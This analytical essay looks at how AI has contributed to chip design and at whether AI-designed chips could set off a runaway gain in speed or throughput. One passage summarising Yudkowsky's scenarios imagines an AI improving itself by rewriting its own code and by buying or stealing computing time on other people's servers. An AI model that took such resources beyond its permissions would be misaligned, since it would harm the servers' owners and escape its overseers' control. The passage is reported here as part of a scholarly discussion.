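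Epoch AI estimates that all AI data centres together had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Chips have become more efficient, but companies have installed them faster than efficiency has risen, so total power consumption keeps growing.

How quickly efficiency rises is less clear. Epoch AI's overview gives both 40 percent a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, but the latter is only 29 percent a year. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives a doubling every two years, which does match 40 percent. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, a gain of 32 percent a year, so the slower rate seems closer for recent chips. Davidson and colleagues expect about a hundredfold further gain from present chip technology, which would take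 14 years at 40 percent a year and about 18 at 29 percent.

FLOPs per joule can understate the gain for AI systems that mostly write text. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The first figure is based on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

With a fixed supply of electricity, a company that runs a few copies of an AI at high serial speed has to run far fewer copies in total. In the GPU system that SemiAnalysis tested, making output ten times faster for each user cut the output per GPU to a thirtieth. GPUs use less power when they are waiting than when they are busy, so the energy per token may not have risen thirtyfold, but the fast setting clearly needs much more.

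Cerebras says that the CS-4 eases this trade, with up to ten times the throughput per watt of its predecessor. Very little of that gain can come from more efficient arithmetic, because the new wafer does twice the operations for nearly twice the power, an improvement of perhaps 6 percent in operations per joule. The rest must come from how the system uses its wafers. One possible source is an arrangement described by 快科技, in which AMD's GPUs read the tokens of the user's prompt in parallel and the wafers write the answer one token at a time.

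## What has AI added to chip design so far?

AI has mostly shortened parts of the design work and made some circuits smaller. The few direct speed gains are a few percent. Companies measured most of these gains on their own chips, so outsiders can rarely check them.

### From specification to silicon

A new chip goes through five kinds of work, and engineers often have to go back a step:

1. **Architecture.** Engineers decide what the chip will contain, such as the number of cores and the amount of memory.
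2. **Logic.** They describe what the circuits do in each clock cycle, in a hardware language such as Verilog. Software then turns the description into a network of logic gates, a step called synthesis.
3. **Layout.** They choose a position for every component and a route for every wire.
4. **Verification.** They simulate the design to look for errors, usually alongside the other steps.
5. **Manufacture.** They send the finished layout to a factory, which is called taping out the chip.

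*Design Conductor*, a report from the start-up Verkor (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), puts the cost of developing a leading-edge chip at well over $400 million. The work takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. Verification often accounts for more than half the spending, because a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars and nobody can patch a faulty circuit afterwards.

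Amdahl's law applies to the schedule too. If layout takes six months of a two-year project, doing it instantly still leaves 18 months. An AI that improves the first four steps is also limited to the transistors the factory offers.

### Smaller arithmetic circuits

An adder can work out the carries between digits one at a time, which is slow but takes few gates, or use extra gates to work out many at once. A 64-bit adder has far too many possible arrangements to try them all.

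*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning at Nvidia to search for good arrangements of the carry network. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the score each one earns. Here, each action adds or removes one element of the network. Synthesis software then builds the circuit from real gates, and the score is the resulting drop in area and delay. Synthesis could take 36 seconds for each 64-bit design, so the team ran 192 copies of the software in parallel.

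At the same delay, the best learned adders were up to 16 percent smaller than earlier designs at 32 bits and up to 30.2 percent smaller at 64 bits. Those earlier designs were standard textbook adders and the results of earlier search methods. Some of the learned adders were also both smaller and faster than those from a commercial tool. Roy and colleagues didn't include power, because simulating it would have taken too much computing. A smaller adder probably uses less energy, since it has less capacitance to charge.

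Nvidia said in 2022 that its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, contain nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed by AI. These circuits are a small part of the chip. Even if each copy had 10,000 transistors, together the copies would contain less than 0.2 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to code. Automatic tests score the changes, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports one contribution to hardware, a change to Verilog code that removed unnecessary bits from a matrix multiplication circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised. Google put the change into an upcoming TPU but published no figure for the area, energy or delay it saved.

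The numbers in the announcement are all for software:

| Software change | Gain claimed by Google |
|---|---|
| One routine used to train Gemini, its language model | 23 percent faster |
| Gemini's training as a whole | 1 percent less time |
| FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use | up to 32.5 percent faster |
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | 0.7 percent of computing capacity recovered |

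The first two figures imply that the routine took up only about 5 percent of Gemini's training time. These gains reach existing chips as soon as Google installs the new code, while a circuit change can only take effect in the next chip.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) claimed that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said one of its circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of TPUs. Google again gave no measurement of the circuit, but it said AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for choosing which data to drop from fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

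In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim about the chip the company is developing with Broadcom. He said OpenAI's models had greatly reduced the area of some components and shortened the schedule, but he gave no figures. He added that human designers could have found the same improvements with more time.

### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

AlphaChip, also from Google, works on layout. A large chip has dozens of blocks, each containing many small logic gates and some much larger components called macros, which are mostly memory. The macros' positions largely determine how far signals have to travel. There are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to place 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 cells.

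Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*, treat placement as a game:

1. A neural network receives the list of connections and the positions of the macros already on the grid.
2. It chooses a cell for the next macro, ignoring cells that would break the rules on crowding.
3. After the last macro, a simpler method positions the logic gates, treating connections like springs that pull components together.
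4. The program scores the finished layout and adjusts the network to make high-scoring choices more likely.

The score is

reward = −(wire length) − *λ* × (congestion) − *γ* × (density)

where congestion measures how crowded the wires are, density measures how crowded the components are, and both weights, *λ* and *γ*, are 0.01. These quantities stand in for the chip's real power and speed, which take much longer to calculate. Engineers who place macros by hand may wait up to 72 hours for software to evaluate one attempt.

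The network first practised on 20 blocks for 48 hours, which is called pre-training. It then spent up to six hours on each new block. Google compared the results with layouts that its engineers had made by hand for five blocks of a TPU:

| Measure | Human layouts | AlphaChip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total area | 5.81 mm² | 5.66 mm² | 2.6% less |
| Total power | 14.1 W | 13.6 W | 3.8% less |
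| Total wire length | 202 m | 196 m | 2.8% less |
| Average lateness of each block's slowest signal | 79 ps | 55 ps | 24 ps less |

One block accounted for about 90 percent of the area saving and 80 percent of the power saving. By the cube rule, using 3.8 percent less power would allow a clock about 1.3 percent faster. The timing figures suggest slightly more, since saving 24 picoseconds in a cycle of 1,000 picoseconds would make the clock about 2.4 percent faster. But Google measured timing before the final wiring, when engineers can still fix late signals. For three of the five blocks, the total delay of late signals was also worse than in the human layouts.

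The larger gain was in design time. Mirhoseini and colleagues write that AlphaChip needed less than six hours, whereas human experts needed months.

Google has since used the method widely. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), Google taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google DeepMind claims that AlphaChip's layouts improved with each generation and names MediaTek, a large Taiwanese chip designer, as an outside user.

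### The dispute over AlphaChip

Igor Markov, who also wrote the 2014 review of the limits on computing, is one of AlphaChip's main critics. In *The False Dawn* (2023), he argued that the method performed worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. He relied on two studies, one from inside Google and one by a university team that includes Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng.

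Goldie and colleagues replied that the university team hadn't run their method properly. The team had skipped pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues consider the method's main advantage. On one test processor, AlphaChip took 48 hours without pre-training to come close to the result it reached in six hours with pre-training. The team had also used 26 programs instead of 512 to gather experience, stopped some runs too early, and tested on manufacturing processes much older than Google's.

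They also accused Markov of not disclosing that he had co-written the internal study, or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. A Google committee had decided that the study's experiments didn't support its conclusions. *Nature* began an investigation in 2023 and published an addendum to the paper, instead of a correction, in September 2024. Google released a pre-trained version of AlphaChip the same month.

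The university team then revised its study to answer the criticisms. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) used Google's pre-trained version, ran 256 programs to gather experience, trained for twice as long as recommended and added 7-nanometre test designs. They also improved the simulated annealing.

The table shows their results for Ariane, a small open-source processor, in a 7-nanometre process. The target clock cycle was 900 picoseconds, and every layout missed it.

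| Method | Wire length | Power | Lateness of slowest signal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.01 m | 505 mW | 108 ps | 36 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 m | 503 mW | 124 ps | 11 hours |
| Commercial tool from Cadence | 0.84 m | 504 mW | 124 ps | 2 minutes |
| Human expert | 1.18 m | 508 mW | 104 ps | under 12 hours |

The human layout had 40 percent more wire than the commercial one, yet its clock could run about 2 percent faster and it used only 1 percent more power. Total wire length is therefore a poor guide to speed, which depends on the slowest path. Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's reward is a poor guide too. Across 30 good layouts, the correlation between the ranking by reward and the ranking by slowest signal was only 0.05, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

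Layout mattered more on a larger 7-nanometre design called BlackParrot, where the human layout allowed a clock about 12 percent faster than AlphaChip's. Across all nine combinations of design and process, the commercial tool used 9 to 34 percent less wire than AlphaChip. AlphaChip did better than simulated annealing on one measure, the total lateness of its signals, which was lower in five of the nine cases according to the published table, although Cheng and colleagues count six.

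Goldie and colleagues also object to comparisons with commercial tools released after their paper, since those tools may have borrowed from it. But Cheng and colleagues tried a 2019 version of Cadence's tool on Ariane, and it still used 13 percent less wire than AlphaChip.

In Google's own blind test in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Google can't publish the detailed comparison because of the tools' licences, and it hasn't released all its code and data. So AlphaChip may well help with the TPU blocks Google trained it for, but the public tests don't show it beating good commercial software.

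Later work leaves the question open. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists newer placement methods based on reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues object that many such methods were tested only on old contest designs, and that the tests didn't measure the power and timing of the finished layout.

### Agents that design a whole processor

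Language-model agents now attempt the entire process from specification to layout. Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, received a 219-word description of a simple processor and produced several complete layouts in 12 hours without human help. Krishna and colleagues describe the main stages:

1. The agent wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing instructions through the processor cycle by cycle.
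2. It wrote the Verilog code and a test for each part.
3. It ran test programs on the simulated design and compared every result with those of Spike, a trusted software model of the same type of processor.
4. It used timing reports from the layout software to find slow circuits and redesign them.

In one test, the processor stored the wrong number after jumping to another part of the program. The agent traced the error to an instruction that the jump should have cancelled. It also chose a fast multiplier design that wasn't mentioned in its instructions.

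The finished processor ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, short of the 1.6 GHz Verkor had asked for. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to an Intel Celeron's from 2011. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs. Krishna and colleagues call the layout ready for manufacture, but Verkor would have to adapt the design to a real process before anyone could make it.

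The 12 hours also can't be compared directly with the 18 to 36 months for a leading-edge chip. The processor fits in a square 70 micrometres wide, and an H100 has about 166,000 times that area. Verkor didn't time human engineers on the same task, so the report shows that an agent can complete the process, but not how much time it saves.

*CHIA* (2026), which presents software for this kind of research, cites a later Verkor report about an agent that took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models.

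Other projects leave people in charge of the main decisions. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested techniques such as running instructions out of order, and decided when to stop. Agents wrote the code and tested it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The worker agents ran 115 simulations and prepared 40 versions for the FPGA, but made only four runs on it. An FPGA catches errors that a simulation might miss, but it runs much more slowly than a purpose-built chip, so it can't show how fast the final processor would be.

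Established suppliers are also selling agents. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites February 2026 announcements from Cadence and Siemens of agents for chip design and verification. If these products work well, they could save the most money in verification, since it is the largest cost.

### Ricursive Intelligence

AlphaChip's lead authors, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate the whole chip design process. Its launch announcement, reposted in *Ricursive Intelligence Launches Frontier AI Lab to Transform Semiconductor Design* (Nenni, 2025), describes a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips train better AI. By January 2026, the company had raised $335 million and was valued at $4 billion, according to *Ricursive Intelligence Secures $4B Valuation for AI-Driven Chip Design* (Hawley, 2026).

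Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* reports Goldie's claim that Ricursive's approach shortens design "from years to weeks". Ricursive hasn't published a chip or a timed project to support this. *Ricursive*, the company's profile on the website of the chip-design conference DAC, lists its funding and its team's research prizes but names no chip. Goldie told Hawley that the company would first speed up design for others and might later build its own chips.

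If Ricursive succeeds, a shorter design time would let customers adopt a new manufacturing process or design idea sooner, and a company could afford to make specialised chips for more AI models. It wouldn't by itself make any particular chip faster, and a factory would still need months to produce each one.

### Transistors and factories

Making the transistor itself faster requires new materials, new structures or better manufacturing. In the examples here, AI has sped up research into these or made it cheaper, but hasn't produced a faster transistor.

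Google's 2026 announcement describes how two customers used AlphaEvolve. Substrate, an American start-up developing chipmaking machines, used it to speed up software for lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light or X-rays. Google says the software now runs several times faster, so Substrate can simulate much larger areas of a chip. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry and materials research, used AlphaEvolve to make its models of the forces between atoms run about four times faster. Such models can help researchers choose which materials to test, but the Schrödinger employee Google quotes mentions drugs, catalysts and materials in general, not transistors.

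In a 2023 study in *Nature*, engineers at Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories, measured how using algorithms affects development costs. The study compared people and algorithms at finding settings for a simulated machine that etches deep, narrow holes. Experienced engineers made faster progress at the start, while algorithms were cheaper for the final adjustments. When an expert began the work and an algorithm finished it, reaching the target cost half as much as when the expert worked alone.

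## Could AI-designed chips set off a runaway gain in speed?

If an AI runs on chips it helped to design, a faster chip lets it design the next one faster. Several writers have argued that this loop could increase speed without limit within a few years. The argument fails for serial speed, because factories don't speed up along with the AI and each new generation of transistors is only slightly faster than the last. The argument is much stronger for throughput.

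### A limit point after four years

The philosopher David Chalmers calls the idea a "speed explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose processors double in speed for every two years of their designers' work, and the designers are AIs as capable as people. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is

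2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

so an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process at some point, but he thinks speed could still end up far beyond the human level in a fairly short time. He separates this from an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a cleverer one. Either could happen without the other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument on a mailing list in November 1996. He started with computer power doubling every two years, then changed this to two *subjective* years, as experienced by the researchers. Computer power would then become infinite four years after AI researchers matched human ones. He added that this "recursive Moore's Law" could outpace any rise in a task's difficulty, however steep.

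The economist Robin Hanson replied the next day that computer power isn't the same as intelligence, and that the step to subjective years needed a more detailed argument. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, rejected even the starting point, saying that chips were already close to saturation and that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. He was too early about saturation, since clock speeds kept climbing until about 2003. His complaint about memory has held up better, because the time it takes to read a language model out of memory now often limits the model's speed. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked an essay containing the argument as obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

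Chalmers credits the speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of machine learning. But the equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describe something else. They are

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

where *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AIs, *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on AI researchers. Both *c* and *x* start at 1. The first equation means that cheaper computing buys more researchers for the same money. The second means that more researchers make computing cheaper sooner. Solomonoff sets *A* so that a community of constant size halves the cost of computing every four years. Together, the equations give

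d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

The growth rate of *c* depends on *c* squared, so *c* reaches infinity in a finite time at any positive rate of spending. Solomonoff expected 10,000 human-level machines to cost $100 million by about 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year on more of them, *c* would become infinite about 11 years later. He warned that such infinities usually mean the equations no longer hold, and instead predicted hundredfold growth over those years.

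His model is therefore about throughput per dollar. A community with twice as many AIs does twice as much work, but no single AI thinks any faster.

Yudkowsky's assumption about speed was reasonable when he made it. Desktop clock speeds rose 32-fold between 1994 and 2003, doubling every 1.8 years.

### Better computers for Intel's engineers

A weak version of the loop has existed for decades, since better chips run better chip-design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. It hasn't caused a runaway, and Yudkowsky explains why in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He asks what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had to work with the computers of 1998, or could use those of 2018. He guesses that the doubling time would move from 18 months to 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, because as far as he knows,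 the speed of the engineers' computers isn't what limits their progress.

Faster chips can set off a runaway gain in speed only if the AIs running on them do nearly all of the chip design. By Amdahl's law, AIs that do half of the design work can at most halve the design time, however fast they run. AI has so far automated only part of the work, far less than a runaway gain would need.

### Waiting for the factory

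Suppose AI does take over all of the design. The new chip still has to go through a factory, and its makers have to test it. A simple model of the time that one generation takes is

months per generation = *D*/*s* + *F*

where *D* is the design time at the AI's original speed, *s* is how many times faster the AI has become, and *F* is the time for manufacturing and testing, which doesn't depend on how fast the AI thinks. Three illustrative cases show how much depends on *F* and on the gain from each generation:

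| Design time, *D* | Factory time, *F* | Speed gain per generation | Time for ten generations | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0 | 2 times | 48 months | 1,024 times |
| 24 months | 6 months | 2 times | 108 months | 1,024 times |
| 24 months | 6 months | 12 percent | 212 months | 3.1 times |

The top row is Chalmers's case. Ten generations take just under 48 months, and so would a million. With a factory time of six months, that limit disappears, because every generation takes at least six months. By the tenth generation, the AI would finish the design in about a day and a half, then wait six months for the factory, which would feel to it like 256 years. Its speed would still double about every six months, which is extremely fast, but the growth would be steady instead of explosive.

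The bottom row uses 12 percent, the typical gain in transistor speed from a new process node. With gains this small but no factory time, the series would still converge to a limit point at 224 months. With factory time included, nearly 18 years of self-improvement would only triple the AI's speed.

The real values of *D* and *F* are known only roughly. Krishna and colleagues estimated 18 to 36 months for a leading-edge chip, including verification. For the factory, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill allow months to bring a new technology into production and "many months" to print a stock of chips (*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought, 2025). Six months is therefore probably a low value for *F*, and 12 may be closer.

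Even these figures are too optimistic, because a new design brings the 12 percent gain only on a new node. TSMC's N2 and A14 nodes are about three years apart, and much of that time goes into trial wafers and new equipment. The last row of the next table assumes that half of the 36 months is thinking and half is physical work. Every row has a gain of 12 percent per generation, so each ends at 3.1 times the original speed.

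| Case | *D* | *F* | Ten generations with the loop | Ten generations without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick design, quick factory | 18 months | 6 months | 174 months | 240 months |
| Slow design, slow factory | 36 months | 12 months | 348 months | 480 months |
| A new node each time | 18 months | 18 months | 294 months | 360 months |

In the most realistic case, a threefold speed-up arrives five and a half years sooner with the loop than without it, but still takes more than 24 years.

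A very fast AI might get around the wait by skipping generations. While the factory built one chip, the AI could design the next five and build only the last. This might work for circuits, which software can simulate well, but it is much less promising for new transistors and materials, where engineers have to measure real wafers before they know what to change. The AI might also find ways to shorten *F*, as Forethought expects, but a chip's layers must be laid down one after another, and each takes time.

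Heat limits the final speed as well. Suppose every generation did double the speed, but heat capped it at five times the starting speed, the top of Turchin's range. With *D* = 24 and *F* = 6, the first chip would take 30 months and reach twice the starting speed, the second would take another 18 and reach four times the starting speed, and the third would take another 12 and reach the limit. The gains would therefore end after five years.

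### Three loops at different speeds

Forethought makes the best case for a large effect. It doesn't depend on serial speed at all, because it measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. The essay separates three loops:

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | about 50% |
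| Chip technology | Chip designs, factory processes and equipment | Months to update factories, many months to print chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building the factories | Years to build a factory | about 80% |

Forethought's estimate is 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and 90 percent for all three loops. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they don't account for regulation or conflict.

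The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because of their returns. In Forethought's test, a loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Each doubling then takes less time than the last because it can draw on more than twice the resources. Chip production is at this threshold, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots pushes it over. For software, Forethought's essay cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, it gives about 5 doublings of FLOPs per second per dollar for each doubling of hardware research. That figure would be lower if only the thinking doubled and the laboratories didn't, but Forethought still expects it to stay above 1.

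The software loop would probably start first. AI companies have the data to automate their own work, and software engineers can test an idea without building anything physical. Chip researchers, by contrast, often learn their skills from each other in person, and their experiments need physical equipment. Even if AI took over both kinds of research on the same day, software would drive most of the early progress because software research has a shorter delay.

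According to a summary quoted in *The AI explosion might never happen*, Davidson earlier forecast that AI would take a median of 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them, with an 80 percent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. In the model with *D* = 24 and *F* = 6, the first chip generation alone takes 2.5 years. Most of the chips in use during such a transition would come from designs already under way when it began.

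### What eighteen times the research bought

Forethought's figure of 5 agrees with a well-known set of data. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated the research effort behind Moore's law from semiconductor companies' research spending, adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as much effort as in the early 1970s.

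Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over 4 times. That makes about 5 doublings of output for each doubling of effort.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Bloom and colleagues as evidence that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors needs ever more research. In the semiconductor case, each doubling of transistor counts took about 14 percent more work than the one before, so a fixed number of human researchers would have progressed more and more slowly. But if the researchers were AIs running on the chips, and each doubling of transistors doubled the number of AIs, then on these figures progress would speed up, because the workforce would grow much faster than the work.

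This also shows why Yudkowsky was wrong to claim that recursion can keep getting faster however hard the task becomes. If each generation makes the AI twice as fast but takes three times as much work as the last, each one takes 50 percent longer, even if manufacturing takes no time. The times shrink only if speed grows faster than the work.

The high returns are for transistor counts and computing per dollar, but switching speed has a different history. The next table compares clock speeds with research effort, assuming that effort kept doubling about every ten years, as it did on average in the data from Bloom and colleagues.

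| What improved | Period | Doublings of output | Doublings per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 21 | about 5 |
| Desktop clock speed | 1994–2003 | 5 | about 6 |
| Desktop clock speed, including short bursts | 2003–2023 | 0.9 | about 0.5 |
| Transistor speed, at 12 percent per three-year node | Present | 0.16 per node | about 0.55 |

Until 2003, returns in clock speed were as good as returns in transistor counts, although deeper pipelines made some of that gain less useful than it looked. Since then, returns in clock speed have been well below 1, so a loop that ran on serial speed alone would slow down. At a return of 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as much research, but an AI running twice as fast does only twice as much in the same time. On the last row's figures, each node takes about 22 percent more work than the one before and makes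 the AI 12 percent faster, so each node takes about 9 percent longer than the last, even if the factory takes no time.

The comparison may somewhat understate how much faster chips could have become, because chip companies have aimed most of their research since 2004 at parallel computing and lower power. But TSMC still advertises the speed of each new node, and it achieves a gain of about 12 percent per node with the whole industry's research behind it.

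### More designers instead of faster ones

Chips that do more work in parallel can run more copies of an AI to do chip research, even if each copy runs no faster. Throughput can improve much more than serial speed, since even present chip technology may allow about a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

Extra copies of the AI could test thousands of circuit layouts at once or verify different parts of a chip separately. But work that has to happen in sequence limits the speedup, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a chip generation takes 30 months, including 24 for design, and 10 percent of the design work has to happen in sequence. With unlimited copies, the design would take 2.4 months and the whole generation 8.4 months. Ten generations would take 7 years instead of 25.

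If each of those generations multiplied throughput by 2.5, as the step from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra did at 16 bits, ten would multiply it by about 9,500, far more than serial speed could offer. But Blackwell Ultra also uses twice the power of an H100, and ten such steps would multiply each chip's power use by about 1,000. With a fixed supply of electricity, ten steps with the same gain in efficiency would raise throughput only about ninefold. A large gain would therefore need new power stations and factories as well as better designs.

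The chip production loop would supply those if robots could build them. Forethought estimates that production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. Local politics can also slow this loop more easily than the other loops. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

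In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff wrote that a machine *n* times larger should do much more than *n* times as much science. Human scientists share ideas through speech and writing, which carry little information, while the parts of one large machine could share everything they know. If he is right, counting copies understates the value of more hardware. This is only an intuition, though, and the gain wouldn't shorten the months chips spend in the factory.

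Forethought describes two ways in which slow chips could fit into a fast overall process. In the first, software and chip technology together are too weak to make progress accelerate, so progress also depends on chip production. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the second, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and hardware feedback loops drive progress later.

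### A reactor that depended on slow neutrons

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with a more careful framework in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to make its mind larger, faster or better designed. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round is called *k*. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

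In the Chicago reactor, *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946, and the reaction couldn't have sustained itself. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

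The uranium figures show that a delay can matter as much as a return, though Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that AI resembles uranium. New chips are much like the delayed neutrons. They might raise the total return above 1, but a process that depended on them could grow only as fast as factories delivered them.

He sketches three outcomes for AI:

- If *k* is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one. Moore's law ends partly because faster chips no longer accomplish much more, so Intel has no reason to build new factories.
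- If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, and no single AI matters much.
- If *k* is far above 1 without the delayed gains, one AI improves very quickly by rewriting its own code and by buying or stealing time on other people's servers.

Even in the explosive outcome, the AI starts with improvements that don't need a new chip factory, and it builds much faster processors only after it has invented molecular nanotechnology. This is a large change from Yudkowsky's position in 1996, when his argument relied entirely on faster hardware.

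### Measuring the loop

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) turns a similar idea into a mathematical model. The model includes the gain from each improvement, the delay before that gain helps research, and a "frontier hardness" that measures how much harder further progress becomes. In the chip model, the delay is mostly *F*, and the hardness is the extra work that each new node takes.

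Cunningham and colleagues go further and try to put numbers on a loop, but their main model is about software and holds computing power fixed. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

1. The return to research is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling each year.
2. A 1 percent gain in the efficiency of algorithms raises AI capabilities by about 6.5 percent. For this they use a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
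3. The last quantity is how much research effort rises with capabilities. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

A model that scores one point higher on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive, and on the 16 points the company's models have gained since early 2025. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they expect the effect of each point to keep growing.

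The model includes hardware only in an extended version, where AI earns money that its owners spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower and don't estimate its strength. They leave research on better hardware to future work, so the 9 percent figure isn't evidence for or against a loop that runs through chip design.

Two of their points about software do carry over to chips. The first is that if a system has two necessary parts and AI improves only one, the acceleration stalls after what they call a "growth spurt", because the other part eventually accounts for most of the resources needed. The generation-time model works the same way: AI improves the design stage but not the factory stage. They also point out that a routine running at 50 percent of its possible efficiency can at most double its efficiency, however clever the AI. Similarly, a clock close to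 its heat limit can speed up only a little.

New chips could also keep the software loop going. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of computing power for training and experiments among the main reasons AI research might not accelerate. If AI researchers had plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on, a chip with twice the throughput would help even if it ran at the same clock speed.

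Two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They add that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration in AI capabilities.
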